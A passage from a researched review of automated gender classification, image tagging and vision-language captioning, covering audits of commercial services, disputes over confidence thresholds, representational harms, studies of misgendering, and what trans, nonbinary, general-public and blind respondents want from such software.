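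Publicly naming companies seems to have worked, although the study could not prove that it caused the improvement. The improvement was also specific to the group that the first test measured. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's new error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.5%, but in the test that Scheuerman and colleagues published the following year, Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 27% of trans men.

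Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, objected to the research in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* in January 2019. He pointed out that labelling a face's gender is a different task from face recognition, which police forces use to match faces. The researchers had also tested a version of Rekognition that Amazon replaced in November 2018, and they had not stated a confidence threshold. Wood reported that Amazon had run its current version on more than 12,000 pictures of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

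The point about face recognition is correct, and press reports did confuse it with gender classification. Amazon's own test is hard to evaluate because Wood did not report the accuracy for any group or say where the pictures came from. The test also had no category for anyone except men and women.

### The dispute over confidence thresholds

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, also argued that the audit exaggerated the problem by treating low-confidence and high-confidence classifications alike. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) quotes Amazon's documentation, which recommended a confidence threshold of 99% or more wherever a wrong classification could harm the person in the picture. As evidence that the audit exaggerated the problem, ITIF cited IBM, which had repeated the test on its own classifier and found an error rate of 3.46%, compared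 with the researchers' 16.97%.

ITIF attributed the 16.97% to the original study, but it is the follow-up's figure for darker-skinned women, down from 34.7% in 2017. In *Actionable Auditing, Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) attribute the difference between this figure and IBM's own to the confidence threshold. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

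Suppose a classifier labels 100 women, and the customer discards the 20 answers that fall below the threshold. Of the remaining 80 answers, 77 are right and 3 are wrong. The error rate among the accepted answers is only 3.75%, but 23 of the 100 women did not get a correct label.

Someone searching a photo library can do without the missing 20, but a gate that opens only on a confident "Female" would keep those 20 women out. Buolamwini and Gebru found that IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a 99% threshold would discard a larger share of the answers for darker-skinned women.

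Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports Buolamwini's reply. She argued that a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, that customers often keep a product's default settings, and that some keep using old versions. The Washington County Sheriff's Office, an Amazon customer in Oregon, told reporters that it neither set nor used a threshold. According to Biometric Update, a group of AI researchers then argued in an open letter that testers should examine systems as people use them.

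The sheriff's office's answer shows that a paying customer may not follow a recommendation in the documentation, but it does not show how customers handle gender labels, because the office used Amazon's software to match faces. Amazon was right that a careful customer could reduce the errors, but the researchers were also right to report the results an ordinary customer would get. It would have helped if either side had published the error rate at several thresholds and the number of people left unlabeled at each.

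Nobody can say how much a confidence threshold would have helped trans people in 2019, because Scheuerman and colleagues scored the labels as the services returned them and did not report how confident the wrong answers were. They mention in passing that Clarifai labelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket masculine, with a score of .951. A 99% threshold would have removed that label.

The open letter also criticised Amazon's classifier for having only two categories and cited Keyes's review of the research, VentureBeat reported. The argument about thresholds had not addressed the number of categories, and Wood's post does not mention trans or nonbinary people.

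### A classifier built for a survey

Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024), in *Decoding faces*, built their own classifier rather than testing a commercial one, so that people could experience an automated gender label and describe their reaction. They trained a small neural network on part of a set of 2,000 celebrity photographs, half labelled as men and half as women, and put it in an online survey. Participants submitted a picture of themselves, which the program labelled "man" or "woman". They then reported whether the label was correct, how uncomfortable they had felt, and whether they thought a wrong label from a machine was worse than one from a human.

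Many participants strongly agreed that the machine's mistake was worse, but almost as many thought it was less serious or no different. Beretta and colleagues rightly call the findings preliminary. The paper does not state how many people took part. The classifier did well on its training pictures but erratically on others, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its examples instead of a general pattern. One passage describes the episode as "intentional misgendering" without explaining whether the program gave some people wrong answers on purpose.

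The paper also contradicts itself. In the results, people who made less effort to express their gender through their faces felt more discomfort, but the discussion suggests that people who make more effort are more prone to distress. The study's design would be useful to repeat with a larger sample and a real product, but the study does not bear on the accuracy of any commercial service.

### Which of the tested products remain

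IBM and Microsoft had the best combined results for trans men and women, and Amazon and Clarifai had the worst. Of the four, only Amazon and Clarifai still offer gender labels.

Amazon's error rate for trans men may no longer be the 38% reported in 2019. The company has had years to change the model, and the follow-up to *Gender Shades* found large changes within months. Quaresmini and Zanotti nevertheless relied on the 2019 figures in 2025. The 0% accuracy for nonbinary people still applies because Amazon's classifier still returns only "Male" or "Female".

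### From wrong labels to harm

A test shows what a service returned for certain photographs at a certain time. The people in the Instagram pictures probably never learned how the classifiers had labeled them, and no business treated them differently because of it. Amazon's software gave trans men 134 wrong labels, which shows what could have happened if a company had used it on them. The tests don't show how often companies did so, or with what results.

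The number of errors also does not measure the harm, because it matters which way people are misclassified. Suppose the ferry company that charges women £8 and everyone else £10 had used Amazon's 2019 classifier. It would have overcharged about 9 in every 100 trans women and undercharged about 38 in every 100 trans men. A women-only area using the same classifier would have turned away the 9 trans women and let in the 38 trans men. Trans men are misclassified more often, but the misclassified trans women lose money in the first case and are shut out in the second. Some of the undercharged trans men might still mind the word "Female" on their ticket far more than they value the £2 saving.

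A product that mislabels 9% of trans women is unfit to decide who may enter a women-only area that welcomes them, even if its vendor reports a low average error rate. Lower error rates would not resolve the complaints about missing labels or about trusting software over a person's word.

Further testing would also carry risks. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that audits of face software can hurt the people they are meant to protect, since the data is sensitive and companies often use the technology in questionable ways. A public collection of faces labelled "transgender" would help auditors, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build a detector of trans people. Scheuerman and colleagues kept no usernames and destroyed their photographs afterwards to protect the people in them, so nobody can run the same pictures through the version Amazon sells today.

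## Tests of image tags, captions and general-purpose models

Researchers also tested the services' tagging features on the Instagram photographs that had shown how often gender classifiers mislabel trans people. Unlike the classifiers, a tagger can return both "man" and "woman", or only "person", so in principle it could avoid misgendering anyone.

### Tags on the Instagram photographs

Scheuerman and colleagues used 100 pictures for each of their seven hashtags and read the tags from all five services. They looked for words that name a gender and for words that imply one, such as types of clothing. Google's service had no gender classifier, but it gave the tag "lady", with a score of .864, to a trans man with long wavy hair, winged eyeliner and red lipstick. Microsoft's service tagged him "woman".

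Tags also contradicted each other, as they had when the researchers tested the services on stock photographs. Microsoft tagged a woman in a low-cut red dress "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". It gave a muscular trans man both "man" and "woman", although its face classifier had labelled him correctly.

A list that mixes male and female tags is more likely a side effect of scoring each word separately than a way to describe someone who is neither a man nor a woman. Mixed tags can hurt people who identify as a man or a woman. One trans woman wrote in her caption that she felt dysphoric, meaning distressed by a mismatch between her gender and her body or how others treat her. Every classifier labelled her female, but Microsoft's tags for her were "woman", "girl" and "man". The vocabulary was also mostly limited to the two genders. The researchers found "man", "male" and "boy", but not "trans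 man".

One agender person wore a T-shirt printed with "not cis", short for "not cisgender". Amazon's classifier labelled this person female, and the other three labelled them male. The shirt was the only statement about gender in the picture, and none of the classifiers could use it.

The services' tags treated women as the special case. Scheuerman and colleagues saw "actress", "starlet", "military woman" and "women's shorts", but only two comparable tags for men, IBM's "muscle man" and "male person". Microsoft and Clarifai tagged a woman "beautiful", while no service tagged a woman "handsome" or "rugged". The researchers described these patterns but did not count how often they occurred.

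### Portraits of members of Congress

*Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested image-recognition systems on official portraits of members of the US Congress and about 198,000 pictures that members posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018. The portraits make a good test because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and faces the camera.

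To check whether Google's tags were correct, the researchers paid online workers to review 9,250 of the tweeted pictures. Each worker saw a picture with five possible tags, some that Google had returned for it and some taken from other pictures, and chose the ones that applied. The workers usually agreed with Google, and did so more often when Google's confidence score was higher. Most tags were therefore correct, but which correct tags a person received depended heavily on gender.

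| Google's results | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits in which it detected the woman or man | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Tweeted pictures in which it detected the women or men whom workers saw | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Tags per portrait about the body | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Tags per portrait about occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Portraits tagged as smiling | over 90% | under 25% |

The two rows on tags per portrait are estimates that hold race, age and party constant. The last row needs careful interpretation because it is hard to decide what counts as a smile. One of the researchers judged that 91% of the women and 86% of the men were smiling, so Google's tags were about right for women but badly wrong for men.

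More than half of the women's portraits received the tag "hairstyle" and hardly any of the men's did, although women were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. "Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google assigned to women more often than to men. Amazon tagged men "attorney" and "executive", and tagged women "teen", "girl" and "kid", although nobody in the portraits was under 34. Microsoft returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits of women that showed neither.

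Schwemmer and colleagues explain how a tagger could learn to leave out the tag "suit" for a woman who is wearing one. If every man in the training pictures wears a suit and no woman does, the model learns not to guess "suit" when it detects long hair.

Such tags can mislead researchers who use them. Google returned "girl" for about 5% of the pictures that congresswomen tweeted and 1.5% of those that congressmen tweeted. Google also used that tag for the congresswomen themselves, so the difference does not necessarily mean that congresswomen post more about girls.

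Google stopped returning the tags "man" and "woman" in 2020, but a ban on gendered tags would not remove "hairstyle" or "television presenter", because neither contains a gender word. The study does not show how the services treat nonbinary people, because its categories are mostly binary and it used the workers' perceptions as the correct answers for the tweeted pictures.

### People with Down syndrome

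Rondina, Vinci and colleagues tested Amazon's and Clarifai's services on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it, with each group half male and half female (*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*). They posted the paper in 2025, but it comes from a 2023 conference, so the products may have changed.

Clarifai's tags followed the same pattern as those for Congress. Counting both groups together, it returned 316 tags about attractiveness for women and girls, and 135 for men and boys. "Sexy" appeared only on pictures that the gender classifier had labelled female. Clarifai gave tags about education and skill more often to males. Some pictures received both "Man" and "Woman", or both "Boy" and "Girl".

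Clarifai's tagger returned exactly 20 tags for each picture, which may explain some of the confusion, since a model that must fill a list will include weakly supported tags. It also had trouble with the simpler distinction between one person and several. All 400 pictures showed one person, but Clarifai used "Person" instead of "People" for only 56 of them, while Amazon got 399 right.

The gender classifiers labelled 85% of the males with Down syndrome correctly. Amazon's classifier was correct for 94% of the other males and Clarifai's for 97%. All the mislabelled males with Down syndrome were children or teenagers, so age may explain part of the gap. Among the pictures with a known age, about a third of the people with Down syndrome were under 20, compared with a fifth of the others.

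The results also bear on the dispute about confidence thresholds. If a customer accepted only answers with at least 99% confidence, as Amazon advises for sensitive uses, Amazon's classifier would correctly label 66% of the males with Down syndrome and 90% of the other males. The threshold would reduce wrong labels but leave a much larger share of the males with Down syndrome without a correct one.

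### Four kinds of harm

None of these tags directly causes anyone to lose money or a job. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes allocational harm, the unfair loss of resources or opportunities, from representational harm, which lowers a group's standing in society. It divides the representational harms of image tagging into four types.

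- Reifying a group means treating it as natural and fixed, with boundaries that anyone can see. A tag of "woman" can do this even when it is correct, because it implies that appearance settles the matter. Katzman and colleagues even count apparently perfect gender tagging as a sign of reifying, since they think such accuracy impossible.
- Stereotyping a group means spreading over-general beliefs about it, as when a service tags female doctors "nurse". They also cite the finding that taggers mention men's professions and women's looks.
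- Demeaning a group suggests that its members deserve less respect. Google Photos once tagged Black people "gorillas". A tag of "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes is a milder case, and Katzman and colleagues think misgendering can demean people too.
- Erasing a group means failing to recognise its members or the things that matter to them. A tagger does this if it has no word for nonbinary people, or if it omits "person" when somebody wears a hijab.

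Katzman and colleagues treat denial of self-identification separately because it harms particular people by tagging them without their knowledge or consent. They argue that if a service does this routinely, it can lead to all four group harms.

The taxonomy helps explain how a label can do harm even if the person in the picture never learns of it, a question the epistemic argument left open. Other people read the tags, which may influence what they believe about a group. Katzman and colleagues support this with examples, not with an experiment on people who read tags, so the size of the effect is unknown. Someone who thinks that being a woman is a matter of visible, fixed sex will also not accept that a correct tag of "woman" reifies anything.

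### One picture with and without a gender tag

Katzman and colleagues give as one example a photograph of women marching for the right to vote, which a service tags "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are correct, but they would fit any crowd walking down a street. They omit the reason for the march, which was that the law treated the marchers differently because they were women, and the researchers call this omission erasure.

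Adding the tag "women" would help people searching for photographs of women protesting find the picture. But the tagger would have to infer the marchers' gender from their hats, skirts and faces, and it would do the same for every other picture in the collection. The tag would be wrong about any marcher who did not identify as a woman. Removing the tag avoids mislabeling such a marcher and stops the service from implying that gender is visible, but it also hides the picture from those searches.

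Katzman and colleagues do not think one rule can settle which tags an image-tagging system should leave out. A social media company might reasonably remove tags that could demean people, while the makers of a tool for blind users might decide that omitting gender is worse than sometimes getting it wrong.

A tag such as "suffrage march" would avoid much of the conflict because it describes the event without classifying anyone in it. However, a tagger can return that tag only if it is in the vocabulary. A system that writes its own sentences is not limited in this way, and can quote a banner in the picture that reads "Votes for Women".

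### General-purpose models and hidden faces

General-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, take a picture and a written question and reply in ordinary prose. They can write "a person in a grey suit", use "they", or decline to guess the person's gender. The response depends a good deal on the question.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four openly available models with more than 800 generated pictures of people at work in 15 occupations. Each figure was faceless or obscured, so nothing visible indicated gender. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models used gender-neutral words almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, usually male, as it did for 80% of delivery drivers.

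They then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" For each occupation, the table gives the percentage of pictures for which each model answered "male" and the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
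| Librarian | 85% | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The models did not label most hairdressers female, so they were not simply following the statistics. When one of them was prompted to explain its guess about a florist, its output mentioned that people associate flower shops with women and then gave the answer "male". Real photographs of construction workers and nurses whose gender was unclear gave similar results.

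A general-purpose model that writes "person" in one reply will return "male" in the next if the question allows only two answers. It then works as a two-label classifier, and a developer who wants a gender field for a database would naturally phrase the question that way.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured what the models compute before they answer. A model converts each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, which the researchers compared with the lists for words such as "father" and "wife". For each patch, they found the 20 closest words, counted each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and took the average. If 14 of the 20 words were female, the score would be (14 − 6) ÷ 20, or 0.4. They then averaged the strongest patch scores.

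For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers of the network but dropped sharply towards the end, and the models mostly answered "male". Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male score. The researchers warn that other software reuses these internal numbers, for example to search images or screen content, so gender may still have an influence elsewhere even when a caption is worded neutrally.

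The score correlated only moderately (0.52) with a second method of reading the models. Its word list has just two sides, so a picture can score only as more male, more female or somewhere in between. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method for nonbinary categories.

### How tests score neutral words

Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that models describe gender accurately when it is clearly visible. As in most tests of captions, they count a description as accurate if it matches how the person looks.

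*BioPro* (2025) uses 3,410 photographs marked "unsure gender", because the person has turned away or something hides them, and 10,780 in which annotators recorded a gender. A captioning model does well if it avoids gendered words for the first set and uses them about as often as before for the second. A model that wrote "person" every time would do badly on the second set, so the test penalises caution when a face is visible, even if the person's gender identity is unknown.

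*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models with questions about pictures that each showed one person. The researchers kept only questions that contained a gendered word, such as "man" or "she", and replaced that word with "person" or "this person" before giving the questions to the models. This excluded questions that were already neutral, as questions about a nonbinary person might be.

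In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had a model label people in generated pictures "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell". They left out "nonbinary" partly because such models rarely treat it as an option. The people were invented, so they had no gender identity for the model to get right. A model that answered "nonbinary" would also be guessing from appearance.

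*Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of generated pictures, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to rate each person's presentation, rather than gender, as masculine, feminine or indeterminate. It treats the rating as an estimate of how people would perceive the figure, not as a claim about identity. This wording avoids the confusion that the heading "Gender" creates in Amazon's output, though the confusion could return if someone relabels the ratings as "gender".

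### One photograph of a nonbinary person

*Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions* (Glazko and Mankoff, 2025) reports a test of general-purpose tools that used only one photograph. It showed a nonbinary member of the research team, who gave permission for its use, wearing glasses and a gender-neutral suit. The researchers gave the photograph to GPT-4o, Gemini and Be My AI, a tool that describes pictures for blind people. They asked each tool to describe the picture and to write a story about the person, a professional biography, and a dialogue in which the person introduces themselves.

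Glazko and Mankoff counted one of the twelve replies as right about gender. It was Gemini's first description, which used neutral words, but Gemini did not keep to them when the task changed. Most of the other replies described a woman.

The tools' English biographies usually referred to the person as "she", although nobody had asked for the person's gender. "They" or the person's name would have worked equally well.

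The researchers then added a short written statement of the person's identity to the photograph. The tools used it in nearly every reply, although Gemini once mentioned a badge with the person's pronouns and called it "a quiet declaration of her identity". This is an advance over the classifiers of 2019, which could not use the words "not cis" on a T-shirt. But it works only for people who are willing to tell everyone who sees the picture that they are nonbinary.

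One photograph cannot give an error rate, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemini. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 Instagram test on general-purpose models, using a large set of pictures of nonbinary people who had stated their own gender. It is therefore unknown how often current models misgender nonbinary people.

### When models decline to answer

Companies have trained their models to refuse some closely related questions. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4o lists gender among the traits the model should not infer from a person's voice. *The Model Hears You* (2025) tested this with 43 synthetic voices, asking for the gender of a student accused of breaking a dress code and of a rock climber. GPT-4o refused every time. In Glazko and Mankoff's test, the same model described the nonbinary person in the photograph as a woman. The tests are not directly comparable, because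 only the first asked about gender directly, but a rule about direct questions does not prevent a model from using gendered pronouns in a biography.

Sexual orientation shows a similar gap. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), GPT and Gemini models consistently refused to say whether each person in 150 photographs was gay or straight. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90% of the time. But they agreed to alter photographs to make people look "gay" or "straight", which requires an idea of what gay people look like.

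OpenAI has had a policy on photographs since GPT-4 could first analyse images, and in 2023 it reported adding refusals for most requests to infer "sensitive traits" from pictures. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* allowed the model to describe faces to blind users of the Be My Eyes app without naming anyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* pointed out that even a description without a name could misgender a stranger. OpenAI has since replaced this model several times, so these documents show what the company worried about in 2023, not how its current models behave.

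Google's 2020 position that appearance does not reveal gender applied to its tagging service. In Glazko and Mankoff's test of Gemini, only one reply out of four was worded consistently with that position.

*Vision*, Anthropic's current guide for developers who send images to Claude, states that Claude refuses to name people in images. The guide has no rule about gender, so developers who use Claude to write captions have to decide whether to ask for neutral wording and test whether Claude keeps to it.

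## What people say about being classified and described

Researchers have asked transgender and nonbinary people, the general public, and blind people for their views on how software classifies and describes people in pictures. Blind people often depend on such software to tell them what a picture contains. Tests of classifiers, tags and captions do not show how the people in the pictures feel about the output or whether anyone else needs it.

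### Interviews about gender recognition

*Gender is personal* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) reports interviews with transgender and nonbinary people about software that guesses gender from images, video or audio. Participants worried most that the software would put them in the wrong category. The paper connects this fear to the discrimination that already occurs when strangers misread people who do not look or behave as men and women are expected to. In a 2016 survey cited in the paper, 47% of transgender respondents reported some form of discrimination at work because of their gender identity.

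*Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a review of how computing researchers handle gender, reports that transgender and gender non-conforming people feel harmed when a system genders them without their consent. A more accurate classifier would reduce the fear of a wrong label, but it would still assign a gender to people who had not asked for one.

According to Scheuerman and colleagues, participants in the 2018 interviews did see one possible benefit, which was that the software could affirm trans people who identify as men or women. A trans man might be glad if a program labelled him "male", particularly if he had chosen to try it. But he would risk getting the wrong label, since the services tested in 2019 often mislabelled trans men. Two-label software offers no similar benefit to most nonbinary people.

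These interviews record expectations and impressions, so they are better evidence of what people fear than of what has happened to them. People who agree to be interviewed about gender recognition also probably care about it more than most. The interviews can show that some people object, why they object and which benefits they can imagine, but not what share of trans or nonbinary people would agree.

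### Instagram captions beside machine labels

Scheuerman, who had worked on the interviews, looked for similar concerns in Instagram captions. In the 2019 study, Scheuerman and colleagues read some of the captions that users had written for their own photographs and compared them with the image services' labels. People who posted under #man and #woman rarely discussed gender. Those who posted under the trans and nonbinary hashtags told personal stories, stated their gender, or criticised the idea that appearance determines it.

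The sharpest contradiction involved a post tagged #genderqueer, whose caption declared it a "non-binary zone", in capitals, and told readers not to use "girl" or "she". All four gender classifiers labelled the person female. They gave the same label to a #nonbinary user in heavy winged eyeliner, who had written about the "inner turmoil" of wearing makeup when other people associate it with women.

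The classifiers also got the gender of some trans men and women wrong. One trans woman complained that she had spent an hour getting ready and then someone in a shop called her "sir". Microsoft's, IBM's and Clarifai's classifiers all labelled her male. A bearded trans man held up a syringe and wrote in the caption that he was taking testosterone again. Many trans viewers would have recognised what the syringe meant, but Microsoft's classifier labelled him female. Other tags might have pleased the person, as when a trans woman who was having a bad day with dysphoria was tagged "lady" by Microsoft and "girl" by Clarifai.

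Scheuerman and colleagues paraphrased the captions or combined several into one so that nobody could find the users by searching for their words. This was a sensible precaution, but the quotations are not exactly what anyone wrote, and a composite may not describe any single person. The quotations illustrate the conflict between labels and self-description, but they can't show how common each kind of conflict is.

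People also wrote the captions for their followers, who had never seen the services' output, and not in response to the labels. The trans woman was upset about a person in a shop. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that a machine's mistake "could have the same negative impact as human misclassification", or could add to the effect of everyday misgendering. This prediction is based on how people feel about other people's mistakes.

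### Misgendering by other people

There is much better evidence on those mistakes. In the 2024 survey by Jacobsen and colleagues that Quaresmini and Zanotti cite, 59% of nonbinary respondents reported being misgendered daily, 30% weekly or monthly, and 11% once a year or less, compared with 31% of trans men and women in that last group.

Rates of misgendering depend on the setting. *Healthcare experiences of LGBTQ+ people* compares nonbinary people with cisgender people who are not heterosexual. Hospital staff had misgendered 38.7% of the nonbinary respondents and 1.1% of the cisgender respondents. The nonbinary respondents were also less likely to trust the healthcare system (9.4% against 43.0%) and more likely to report that hospital staff had refused them care (20.8% against 5.4%). Misgendering and refusals of care may both contribute to the distrust, but the comparison cannot separate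 their effects.

*Describing Non-Binary People's Encounters with the Healthcare System* draws on open-ended interviews with 21 nonbinary people in Catalonia in 2022. They talked about their names and pronouns, staff who knew little about nonbinary people, and feeling invisible to the health system. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others they know. This is a practical way to reach a small and scattered group, but friends often share experiences and opinions, so 21 similar accounts from one network are weaker evidence of a general pattern than 21 from strangers.

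Quaresmini and Zanotti cite several studies that link misgendering to poorer mental health among trans people, including constant watchfulness, depression and higher suicide rates. They distinguish misgendering a trans woman, which denies that she belongs to the gender she identifies with, from misgendering a nonbinary person, which erases their gender and forces them into one of two others.

It is harder to establish how much of the distress comes from misgendering itself. People who are often misgendered are also more likely to face harassment, rejection by relatives and discrimination at work, any of which could damage their health. Someone who is already depressed may also notice and remember more slights. It is still plausible that misgendering causes distress, and many people say it does, as in the Instagram captions.

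### From human mistakes to machine mistakes

Scheuerman and colleagues, like Quaresmini and Zanotti, infer harm from the effects of misgendering by people. Neither group measured how a machine's label affects the person it describes. Beretta and colleagues tested reactions directly in a survey, but their results were preliminary.

The inference is strong when staff act on a label in front of the person. If the receptionist at the gym reads "Male" on the screen and calls a trans woman "sir", she has the same experience as the woman in the shop, although the mistake came from software. The inference is weaker when a phone app shows the label directly to its user, because no person has judged her appearance, although she may fear that the software has detected something other people are too polite to mention. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that not knowing why a program assigned a label could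 make people doubt how they present themselves. The evidence on distress has almost no bearing on a label that the person never sees.

How often a person is already misgendered matters too. A nonbinary person who is misgendered every day might barely notice one more wrong word from an app, or might find it harder to bear because of all the others. To find out, researchers could show people labels from a real service and track their mood over several weeks, with a comparison group who received no labels. Such a study would have to upset some participants on purpose, which is a good reason to keep it small or to study people who already use such apps.

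### What the general public accepts

For *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues asked 3,745 people which conclusions software should draw from a portrait. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, because workers there had labelled some of the most important image collections. The sample therefore resembles the people whose impressions are used to train classifiers.

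Each participant read one of two invented scenarios. In the first, an advertising company analysed social media users' portraits to choose which products to show them. In the second, an employer analysed applicants' photographs and used the results, along with other information, to decide who was suitable for a job. Participants rated eight inferences on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the inference is acceptable) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 as the neutral point, and gave a reason for each rating. The table shows the average ratings from Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues' *Appendix* (2022).

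| Inference from the face | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 |
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Emotional expression | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Assertiveness | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Likability | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.29 | 5.18 |
| Intelligence | 5.25 | 5.34 |

Participants treated gender as something visible, like glasses and skin colour, and rejected guesses about character in both advertising and hiring. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that most participants found gender inference permissible in advertising and impermissible in hiring. The conclusion about hiring is too strong, because the average rating of 3.82 is slightly on the approving side of neutral and fits divided opinion better than rejection.

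The researchers asked some people whether an inference was "fair" and others whether it was "reasonable", "responsible" or one of three other words, to check whether the wording affected the results. The choice of word made no significant difference.

In both the advertising and hiring scenarios, more than half of those who accepted gender inference wrote that software can tell gender from a face. Others thought the inference was useful, including one who supposed that men would rather not see advertisements for bras. About a third of those who objected to gender inference in advertising believed that software could not tell someone's gender. In hiring, only 17% of objectors gave that reason, and 44% argued that gender was irrelevant to the job. A few participants pointed out that some people do not fit the two categories.

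Engelmann and colleagues find the appeal to usefulness troubling because the purpose of an inference has no bearing on the evidence for it. A face is no better evidence of gender for a company selling shoes than for one hiring an accountant. They are right about the evidence, but participants were asked whether an inference was acceptable, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It is reasonable to accept weak evidence for choosing an advertisement but not for rejecting a job applicant.

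The researchers and several colleagues have since repeated the exercise with other groups. In *AI competent individuals and laypeople tend to oppose facial analysis AI* (2022), Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues found that people's knowledge of AI affected the reasons they gave for their ratings but not the ratings themselves. *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) then surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Across all eight inferences, 58% of the reasons that Japanese participants gave were negative and 31% were positive, compared with 43% negative and 53% positive in Kenya. In all four countries, people were more likely to call an inference irrelevant when the subject was hiring.

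Opinions about gender varied between and within the four countries. Some participants thought a person's gender was obvious from a portrait, while others said that appearance does not imply gender or that gender had become harder to tell. The researchers treated "sex" and "gender" as synonyms when they sorted these comments. Someone who meant that software can usually recognise a person's sex therefore counts as approving of gender inference, whatever they think about gender identity.

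Surveys of the public also include very few of the people whom two-label classifiers always mislabel. Only 0.4% of the 2022 sample, or about 15 people, chose "other" as their gender. The study shows that most cisgender people would probably not mind a program guessing their gender to choose an advertisement, but their acceptance is not consent from nonbinary people, who would be mislabeled more often. The interviews cover the people most affected but do not show how widely others share their views.

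### What blind people want to know

Blind people can have a strong reason to want software to describe strangers. They often use a screen reader, a program that reads the text on a page aloud. It cannot describe a photograph, so websites can attach a written description called alt text. Most people who post pictures do not write any, so companies have turned to image recognition to generate it.

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on what blind and partially sighted people want from image descriptions. On social networks, they want to know the gender, race and physical appearance of the people in a picture. In public, many would like to know who is nearby and what those people look like. Their preferences vary with the setting, but a rule against software mentioning anything related to gender would leave them with less information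 than everyone else in the conversation.

In 2021, Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen-reader users about descriptions of race, gender and disability, focusing on people of colour and on nonbinary and transgender people. The participants therefore relied on descriptions of others and also knew how it felt to be described wrongly. According to Hanley and colleagues, 24 of the 25 thought automatic descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance, such as clothes, hairstyle and skin tone, instead of presuming identity with words like "woman" or "Asian". Many still thought identity terms were worth including in some contexts, for instance when someone posts a picture about their gender or disability.

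One participant argued that if sighted people get clues from a photograph, "we should be given comparable information". Withholding them would imply that blind people do not need such clues or do not make their own judgements. Describing appearance meets much of that demand. A blind listener who hears about a long skirt and earrings can decide whether to infer the person's gender, as a sighted viewer can. Any conclusion also stays private, whereas a gender label would be visible to other users and perhaps to the person in the picture.

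The agreement among 24 people is striking, but it does not show what blind people in general want, because Bennett and colleagues chose participants who were especially likely to have thought about how others describe them. A blind person who has never had trouble with a pronoun might prefer to hear "a woman", which is shorter and usually right.

### Facebook and the museums

In 2021, Hanley and colleagues compared how Facebook and two American museums handled this problem. Facebook had introduced automatic alt text in 2016. To choose the system's vocabulary, it had 30 people pick out the most prominent things in 200,000 photographs, took the 200 most common, and then removed 103 of them, including all the gendered words. The company explained that gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph may show, but it kept "beard" and "jewelry".

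Hanley and colleagues studied the guidelines of the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago, which both had staff write their descriptions by hand.

| Subject | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | Museum of Contemporary Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Never names it | Names it if "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | Names it if evident and verifiable, and otherwise uses "person" |
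| Race and skin tone | Reportedly names race only at high confidence; no public rule on skin tone | Describes visible skin tone; names ethnicity if known | Describes visible skin tone; names race if obvious and known |
| Age | Uses "baby" and "child" but not "young" | Describes it | Describes it |
| Physical disability | No public rule | Describes it | No rule |

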